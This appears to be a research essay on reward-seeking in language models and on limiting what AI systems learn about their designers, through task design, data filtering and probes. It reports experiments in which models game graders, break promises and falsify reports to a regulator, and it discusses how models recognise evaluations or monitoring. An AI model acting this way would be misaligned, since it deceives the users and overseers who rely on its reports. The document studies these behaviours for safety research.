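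Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that seeks reward without hacking, because it could cheat on its unit tests but refrains when it expects a grader to catch it. A model could also learn a particular trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader. If Redwood's models had learned only such tricks, their grader gaps would not necessarily have changed.

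The gaps grew. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward hacker, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger change. Kimi K2.5 may also have responded less because OpenAI's leadership is not its developer.

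*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study, proposes using the measurement as a diagnostic during training. A rising preference for the grader over the developer could point to the parts of training that reward something the model perceives as unintended.

### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws on coding style. Each checkpoint had 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. Each copy worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

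The grader gap, averaged over the 14 sets, rose from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the other three parties. Given the data, the estimated probability of a rise rounded to 1 in each case. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents or more willing to obey anyone described in them. The same documents were used for every checkpoint, so the rise cannot be due to more persuasive writing about the grader.

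The rise was uneven. It was clear on the short Python problems and on the coding task that involved a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller on two other sets, including one of realistic programming exercises, and for some pairs the estimated change was uncertain or slightly negative. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The models may have recalled the documents less often while doing those tasks.

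The promise-breaking test replaced coding style with a behavior that matters more, keeping a promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. Højmark and colleagues found that the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the change of belief than the late one.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
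|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint already broke its promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it trained on any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed the rate little, and most of the effect came from the opposite belief. This is consistent with the model already expecting its grader to reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because all of them made honesty more prominent.

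A comment under *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* instead describes o3 as a model that wants to solve the task in certain coding contexts and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. A wish to finish tasks cannot by itself explain the fall to 9 percent, because in that condition leadership wanted the task finished and only the grader rewarded honesty. The motive could still be confined to certain contexts, though, as the comment suggests. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, most of which were short and simple.

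### Olmo 3

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models. vigji tried to reproduce the rise on Olmo 3 during a course and reported in December 2026 that the attempt had failed. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced the model with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare it before and after reinforcement learning.

Model size is one possible reason. The page for one of the checkpoints, *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, lists versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. OpenAI has not published the size of o3. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have sharper representations of graders, users and developers, which would make the models' beliefs about them easier to change.

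The training differed too. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it imitates sample answers, and *direct preference optimization*, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages include prompts about safety, whereas the o3 run had no safety training. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, as in Redwood's, programs check the answers. The o3 run may have involved far more training of this kind, or more varied training, which, on some accounts, would favor reward-seeking.

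The files vigji published include adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged. The o3 experiments instead retrained all of the weights. This difference is unlikely to explain the result on its own, because the gpt-oss-120b experiments also used adapters and showed large gaps.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. They had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. In early experiments, models could state the new beliefs when asked but often failed to use them in coding tasks. Testing a version of Olmo 3 deliberately trained to please its grader would help. If the method found a large gap in that version but not in the ordinary one, the null result would be good evidence that Olmo 3 does not seek reward in these tasks. If it found no gap in either, the method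 would be at fault.

#### When Olmo starts to mention tests

Reinforcement learning does change Olmo in a related way. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how often the model's written reasoning mentions the possibility that it is being evaluated. They ran each of 444 safety prompts eight times on checkpoints from every stage of training and used another language model to flag reasoning that mentioned this possibility.

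At the end of pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text, about 1.2 percent of its reasoning mentioned a possible test. The share rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning and collapsed after preference optimization. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by a factor of about 1.5 averaged over five sets of prompts. The measurements for this last stage are from Olmo 3.1, which has the same data as Olmo 3 but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

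The rise during supervised fine-tuning probably comes from imitation. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in the data for both of the first two stages. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, and 21 percent of their reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 percent for the preferred answers in the next stage and 1.6 percent for the rejected ones. A model that trains on such remarks will learn to write similar ones, whether or not it has inferred anything about who set the prompts.

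Imitation explains the later rise less easily, since reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Remarks about tests may have helped the model earn reward, or they may have spread through trait hitchhiking. Ai2 has not released the model's answers from this stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not check either explanation.

They also looked for an effect on behavior. On prompts where only some of the eight attempts mentioned a test, the attempts that mentioned one refused more often than the others. The difference was modest and tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though the trend was noisy. Comparing attempts at the same prompt rules out the explanation that some prompts both look like tests and call for refusal. It doesn't show that noticing the test caused the refusal, because a suspicious tone early in an attempt might lead to both.

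These findings are compatible with vigji's. A model can mention tests more often without becoming more willing to follow its grader against users or developers. The two studies also measured different behavior, and only vigji changed the model's beliefs.

### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can check whether it represents a grader that it never mentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

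Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports a test using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes showed that the model distinguished environments whose graders were easy to exploit from other environments. This distinction grew during training, and the model also reasoned more about graders without writing that reasoning out.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, as the untrained coin networks showed. Anthropic therefore also suppressed the activity associated with graders while the model worked. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so it had been using at least some of this information.

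According to Anthropic's card, the effects were mostly superficial. Suppressing grader awareness reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, but did not strikingly increase bad behavior. The representations were less active in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed a good deal while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other factors must also influence those habits.

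Højmark and colleagues point out that these measure grader awareness, which is weaker than reward-seeking. A model can represent that something will score its work and still do what its users want. The o3 experiments come closer to measuring reward-seeking because what the grader rewards in them conflicts with what someone else wants.

### From graders to designers

All of these models had learned from human text before reinforcement learning, and in the o3 experiments the synthetic documents also stated what each party preferred. The models therefore did not have to infer from tasks and rewards that a grader existed or what it preferred. The experiments show that a model can use such knowledge, and that further training can make its behavior depend more on it.

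The results are less informative about designers. OpenAI's leadership stood in for the designer in the o3 experiments, and the checkpoints showed little or no preference for the leadership over fictional EU law. The method can detect such a preference, since it found one in the version of gpt-oss-120b built to please the leadership. But a model may represent its designer accurately and still follow someone else.

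A belief that the leadership likes double quotation marks is also very different from a designer model, which has to use the designer's purposes to predict which tasks they choose. A closer test would be to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about why the designer chose its training tasks, then compare the copies' predictions about the next tasks.

For systems that have never trained on human text, the available examples are much simpler. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Meinke considers it clear that this agent was reward hacking without any concept of a reward model. The coin-collecting agent likewise needed to learn only that running right led to reward in its levels. Neither example is a controlled test of whether an agent models its grader, and both agents were far less capable than current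 language models.

An experimenter could test a system that cannot read, such as a maze solver with memory that lasts between mazes, by giving two copies the same mazes in different orders. One copy would get the mazes in random order, while the other would tend to get hard mazes after it succeeded. If only the second copy came to prepare for a hard maze after each success, it would have learned how the choice of maze depends on its performance. Even then, it might represent only a mechanical selection rule.

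## Whether a restricted system can be held at the task distribution

Suppose a maze solver shows no sign of a designer model when its training ends, even in the test with reordered mazes. This could change later in three ways, and protecting against one may do nothing against the others.

A system has *no gain* if modeling its designer would not earn it more reward in training. Let $J_T$ be the highest average reward that a system of its size can reach with a task prior alone, and let $J_D$ be the highest it can reach if it can also model the designer. No gain means $J_D-J_T=0$. The definition fixes the system's size because a task prior with unlimited memory and data could match any designer model on the training tasks. The coin networks have no gain because they already predict as well as possible.

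A system has *no drift* if its behavior does not come to depend on the designer's purposes as its builders train it for longer, make it larger or give it more varied tasks. The builders could check this by repeating the behavioral test for a designer model on each new version.

A finished system has *no jump* if it does not start to model its designer when it receives new information during use. The information might come from a document, a search tool or an unusual run of tasks.

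A language model trained further on nothing but coin tosses gains nothing by modeling the designer, but it could start doing so as soon as it read a note about why someone picked the coins. A coding system might earn more reward by guessing why people set vague tasks and still not drift toward modeling them, if it made such guesses so rarely at first that training hardly reinforced them. The lack of a gain also doesn't eliminate a designer model. When two methods earn the same reward, luck and starting frequencies decide which one spreads, at least in Geodesic's model.

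### Limiting what the tasks reveal

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a procedurally generated world, which a program builds from rules and random numbers. They think such an AI is much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learns from human text and video. But they warn that even abstract puzzles carry traces of their makers, and that these traces are stronger if the makers tuned the puzzles to resemble problems people care about.

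Information theory limits this leak when a program generates every task. Let $g$ be the designer's purpose, $S$ the generator's settings and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ the tasks. If the designer influences the tasks only by choosing the settings, then

$$I(g;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)\le I(g;S)\le H(S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(S)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the settings. No number of tasks can reveal more about the purpose than the settings do.

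For example, suppose half of all designers want realistic practice with coins and choose the Beta(5,5) setting 80 percent of the time. The other half want a wide-ranging test and choose that setting 40 percent of the time. A learner that has inferred from its tosses that the setting is Beta(5,5) can raise the probability of realistic practice from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac23$, but no further, however many more coins it sees.

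The result is very different if the designer, with the same habits, chooses a new setting for each coin and the learner can tell which setting each coin came from. If eight of the first ten coins come from Beta(5,5), the odds in favor of realistic practice are $2^8\times(\tfrac13)^2$, or about 28 to 1.

The limit is loose for an elaborate generator, because its settings take many bits to specify. The generator behind TabPFN contains some information about its users' needs, since Prior Labs revised it to produce more of the kinds of tables that practitioners work with. The limit also covers only what a system learns from its tasks, so a system that already had good information about why people choose such generators would need no evidence from the coins.

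Some useful tasks are also hard to handle this way. Kumar and Garrabrant note that it is hard even to specify a good transit system for a city without referring to the people who will ride it.

#### A selection rule that ignores the learner

A designer who adjusts the tasks to the learner's progress gives the learner new evidence with each adjustment. If the builders fix the selection rule before training and never let it respond to the learner, the rule counts as another setting of the generator, and the same limit applies. The Sokoban filter comes close to this, because it depended on the failures of earlier programs, not on a later learner's performance.

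Keeping the rule for choosing tasks fixed means giving up the efficiency of an adaptive curriculum. Builders may also find it hard to leave the rule alone. If a run goes badly, they will probably change the tasks. If they then continue training from the old weights, the network will have trained under two rules, and the difference between those rules reflects what the builders wanted.

Builders who have to skew the training tasks can correct for the skew from outside the system, as SAMPLR does for icy roads. The system then has less reason to infer why its tasks are unusual. But the training roads are still icier than real ones, and a system that later found out how often real roads are icy could notice the difference.

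#### Memory that resets

The LessWrong post *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai* describes a general way to restrict an AI by limiting which policies it can choose, where a policy is a complete rule for acting on every possible history. The builders discard physically impossible policies, then those that fail some further test, and the AI follows the best policy that remains. Limits on memory and on communication between an AI's parts are constraints of this kind.

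The test could stop a system from comparing its tasks by requiring it to act the same way on the eleventh task whatever the first ten were. A system whose memory resets after each task, like the coin networks, meets this requirement.

A reset doesn't clear the weights, so the system keeps whatever it learned about its designer during training. A single long task may also contain many smaller ones, with no reset between them. And a system that can write files, or add to a shared library that it later reads, has memory that the reset doesn't clear.

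### Filtering dangerous facts out of training text

Builders who need human text cannot generate it all from a program, but they can remove parts of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in some versions a small classifier then chose which of these to remove. The strictest filter used keywords alone and removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

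The filtered models did no better than chance on dangerous biology when they had to answer without comparing options. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the biology missing from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could resist.

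One of those later protections was *circuit breaking*, which trains small added weights to scramble a network's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid this protection, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous material. Methods meant to remove knowledge after a model has learned it seem mostly to suppress it, so a little more training brings it back.

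The ranking reversed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts. They built 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models now answered well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. Filtering therefore protected against further training but not against facts supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking did protect against supplied facts, but only until somebody trained the model further. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, though no defense held when the researchers both trained a model on dangerous text and gave it the abstract.

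They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no clear benefit over filtering. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Trying to mislead a system about its designer, instead of keeping it ignorant, might backfire in the same way.

#### What a test of ignorance should compare

It is hard to show that a model is ignorant of a subject, because a model can beat chance on a test without knowing the material. On the standard four-option version of the biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, while blind guessing would score 25 percent.

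In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar V (2026) found a similar problem when asking language models about past economic growth and giving them only a date. Some of the models had trained only on text from before that date, so they could not have known the answer. They still scored up to 0.64, where chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1, because dates and eras carry some information about growth.

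Arunkumar V concludes that tests for remembered facts need a comparison with models that cannot remember them. A test for a designer model needs the same kind of control. The control could be a system trained on tasks that occur at the same frequencies but were drawn by a program nobody had adjusted for a purpose. If it scored as well as the system under test, the score would not be evidence of a designer model.

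### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Even after a filter removes statements of a fact, evidence for it can remain scattered across thousands of documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities given code names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the code-named city, and no document identified that city. When asked afterwards which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and without any of the distances in its prompt.

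They also ran a version of the coin experiment in which the models trained on single tosses. A model whose coin landed heads 80 percent of the time gave more probability to "0.8" than one whose coin landed heads 70 percent of the time. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models from this difference alone.

Another experiment is the closest to having a model learn a task distribution. Each model was trained on the outputs of two functions from a set of five, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". Every document gave three inputs and outputs of one function, without naming it or mentioning that there were two. The GPT-3.5 models learned to reproduce this mixture almost perfectly. When asked which functions they had trained on, they did better than the baseline but still poorly. A model can thus have an accurate task prior but only a slight ability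 to describe it, and even a model that could describe it well would still be far from explaining why somebody chose those two functions.

Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which are much more complicated. But newer models have long since overtaken GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the ability improved even between those two. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks they compared, although it had not learned the training data any better on three of them.

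Filtering may also work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, this method does less damage to wanted abilities and became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of sizes. The two trends are opposed, but they come from different models and different kinds of knowledge, so they don't settle whether a larger filtered model has less of the knowledge its builders removed.

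The city experiment depended on the model's knowledge of geography. A network with no such knowledge could have learned the distances equally well without connecting the city to France. Likewise, traces of a designer are most useful to a system that already has information about designers.

### Filtering out text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch with most discussion of AI removed to find out whether gloomy writing about AI makes models behave badly. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main-stage training data, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000.

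They then addressed each model as an AI assistant and had it choose between a harmful and a harmless action. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the filtered model. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, with average scores of 0.49 and 0.48 after later training.

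Adding text worked better than removing it. When invented documents in which AIs behaved well made up about 1 percent of the training data, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. For someone who only wants good behavior, this is a reason not to keep the model ignorant. It doesn't help someone who wants an independent audit, because the added documents give the model even more information about what people want from it.

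The filter left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the experiments did not test whether the models could recognize an evaluation or infer their trainers' aims. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering could remain important for text on how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes a similar filter for material on honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unobserved.

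Such a filter would have to cover every stage of training. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding half a billion tokens of invented documents in the last 1 percent of the run had nearly as much effect as spreading ten times as many throughout it. After later training, the models made harmful choices 15.2 and 13.2 percent of the time, respectively.

Developers also have more to filter than they used to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched the Pile, an older collection of training text, and found no instance of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens. The phrase appears in later collections and is far more common in the data that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes curating such data as a potentially powerful safeguard, but warns that experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow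 to give results.

#### Models that train on old text

Language models trained only on historical text show how hard it is to keep out all later information. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They built a classifier to remove anachronisms, but the model still had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material can get in through wrong catalog dates, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

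*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions another historical model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". The phrase is a trace of the people who assembled the data, not of Victorian London, and a filter for dangerous subjects would not be designed to remove it.

Rewards can also leak information about whoever assigns them. To teach talkie to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues used a modern language model to judge its answers. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles, although its training text predated them by decades. The judge's preferences had reached the model through scores alone. A restricted system graded by people or language models will learn something about its graders in the same way, however clean its data.

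talkie can also use information that arrives in its prompt. Its sources predate digital computers, yet it sometimes writes very simple Python programs after a few examples. Given a function that encoded a message, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

### From dangerous facts to knowledge of a designer

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as facts about viruses. It seems less reliable against broad tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

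Some knowledge of a designer is precise, such as a company's list of test environments or a description of its graders. Such details might appear in only a few documents, and the biology results are fairly good evidence that a filter could keep them out. But the idea that people set tasks for reasons is found in almost everything they write, so no filter could remove it without also removing most human text.

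Evidence of the designer would also be hard to remove from the training data. Dangerous biology is a small part of a language model's training data, and the model can do without it. But if a designer picked the puzzles, the whole training set is evidence of that choice, and removing it would mean replacing the puzzles with others that the designer hadn't wanted.

Continued training also affects the two cases differently. Restoring dangerous biology knowledge requires collecting good data, and the dataset and tests behind these experiments cost over $200,000 to make. Evidence about a designer can arrive without any such effort, because every new batch of chosen tasks may contain some.

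### Christiano's objection

In 2021 Paul Christiano considered a related problem, that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. One remedy he considered was hiding information about humans from the AI, so that it could not reuse a model of them to make these predictions. He granted that this would get around the specific arguments for pessimism he had just published, but he still thought it was probably a bad plan.

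One reason was that anything people make leaks some information about how they think, and a system could exploit even partial knowledge. Christiano allowed that moderate leaks might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on this. He also argued that training itself reveals how people see the world, because a system could infer it from the answers they reward.

Christiano objected more broadly to "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only until someone works out how a system is built. The hidden facts don't change, so the protection weakens as the AI gets better at inferring them. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans and of its own training.

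This objection is strong when the facts are in the data but hard to extract, and weaker when the data does not contain them. The learner in the coin example cannot get past two-thirds by being cleverer, because the tosses contain nothing more about the designer's purpose. So builders who rely on a system's ignorance need to show that their tasks contain too little information, not just that the current system fails to extract it when tested.

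Christiano sometimes hoped to make the training process too complicated for an AI to predict. He imagined including other machine-learning systems in the process so that its complexity could grow along with the AI. He compared this to keeping a secret key or giving the defender more computing power, which are standard ways to protect a message even when everyone knows the encryption method.

### Training against a probe

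Builders could also try to remove the forbidden knowledge through training. They would train a second network, the probe, to extract facts about humans or the designer from the main network's internal states, and penalize the main network whenever the probe succeeded.

One difficulty, raised in the discussion of Christiano's post, is that a probe that already has the facts can answer correctly whatever the main network contains, so its success is no evidence of a leak. In theory, the solution is to measure mutual information between the network's state and a secret that varies at random. For facts about humans, that would require repeating the whole training process in worlds where humans are different, which builders cannot do.

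Researchers could start with a probe that contains no information about humans and train it to answer questions about them, but the probe might then learn the facts from its own training. If they limited its training time or computing power to prevent this, the main network could store the facts in a form that the probe was too weak to read.

A designer's purpose is easier to vary than human nature. Before each of many training runs, builders could toss a coin to choose between two purposes, such as a quick test and a contest. The probe would then be trained to predict the result of the toss from the network. But a network trained on contest puzzles will learn to predict long solutions, and the probe could infer the purpose from that. Penalizing the network when the probe succeeds would damage the task prior it needs. If both purposes led to the same puzzles, the probe would have nothing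 to find. The probe therefore cannot separate knowledge of the designer from knowledge of the tasks by measuring what information the network contains. It would have to detect how the network uses that information.

Exclusion looks easier in a case Arbital mentions, where a system is barred from modeling distant alien civilizations. The rest of the system's knowledge might not need repairs, because no aliens are visible and nothing else depends on them. A designer, by contrast, affects every task the system receives.

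Probes could still be used as monitors, without a penalty. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all demonstrations linking a change inside a model to a change in its behavior have been retrospective. Builders who use probes to watch for drift may get no warning of it, even if they can explain it afterwards.

### Why a narrow system might not change

A narrow system may have no use for a designer model. If a program scores its answers exactly and the tasks come from a fixed source, a designer model takes up capacity without improving the score. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their transformers behaved as if complexity were penalized, which would count against a more complex model that fit no better. This pressure toward simplicity may be weak, though, since the coin networks kept distinctions between histories that made no difference to their predictions.

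The leak may also be too small for training to pick up. Suppose a hint about the designer's purpose raises the success rate from 50 to 50.01 percent. The difference would equal one standard error only after about 50 million attempts with the hint and 50 million without. A leak ten times smaller would need a hundred times as many attempts. This argument gets weaker as training runs grow.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many different purposes fit any set of choices, so a system may be unable to identify the designer's actual purpose. This ambiguity helps keep the designer's aims hidden, but it does less to stop the system from modeling a designer. The system could settle on a wrong purpose and act on it, for instance by treating an examination as practice and taking risks it would otherwise avoid.

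### A theorem prover and a general agent

A theorem prover that has never trained on human text is at one end of the range. A program with fixed settings generates mathematical statements for it, a proof checker awards one point for each valid proof, and the prover's memory resets after every statement. A general agent that trained on the web and then on thousands of kinds of office and programming work is at the other end. Its developers replace the tasks as it improves, and people and language models grade its results. It can search the web and keep notes.

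The prover gains nothing from modeling the designer. Once it has a statement, whether a proof passes depends only on the statement and the proof. A prior over tasks helps it decide what to try first. If 70 percent of statements of a certain shape have proofs by induction, it should start with induction, and learning why somebody chose the generator's settings wouldn't change that figure. A bug in the checker could reward the prover for modeling the checker, but that wouldn't require a model of the designer.

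The agent can succeed more often by considering why somebody wanted the work done. Suppose one in five of its tasks has two plausible readings, and the agent picks the right one half the time by guessing but 90 percent of the time by considering the purpose. Considering the purpose then raises its average success rate by $0.2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.08$, or 8 percentage points.

More training on the same generator shouldn't make the prover drift toward modeling the designer, and a larger network can't learn more from the statements than they contain. Drift is more likely to come from a change its builders make, such as adding textbook exercises to improve its results on real mathematics. Authors choose exercises that the chapter's methods can solve. If 98 percent of the exercises have proofs but only half of the generated statements do, the prover should keep trying longer on exercises. At first,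 it would only need a label that marks them as exercises. With many books by many authors, a model of what authors want from their readers might start to predict more than the labels do.

The agent starts with information about teachers, examiners and employers from its training text, which it can use to model the designer. The 8-point advantage recurs across thousands of kinds of work. If varied training favors strategies that transfer, further training should make the agent rely more on its model of the designer.

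During use, the agent can adjust to a new purpose as soon as it reads one sentence in a document saying that the tests are over and its next results go to a customer. The prover cannot receive such a document. Someone who saw a run of statements about one computer chip could infer something about the person submitting them, but the prover cannot compare one statement with the next.

However, a formal statement can in principle be long enough to describe a world with people in it. A capable enough prover might have to reason about those people to find a proof, much as the filtered biology models used facts that appeared only in their prompts. It would still have nothing to connect those people with the source of its own tasks. A more ordinary risk is that the prover's builders let it save proved lemmas for reuse, which would make it more useful but also give it a lasting record of what people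 had asked it to prove.
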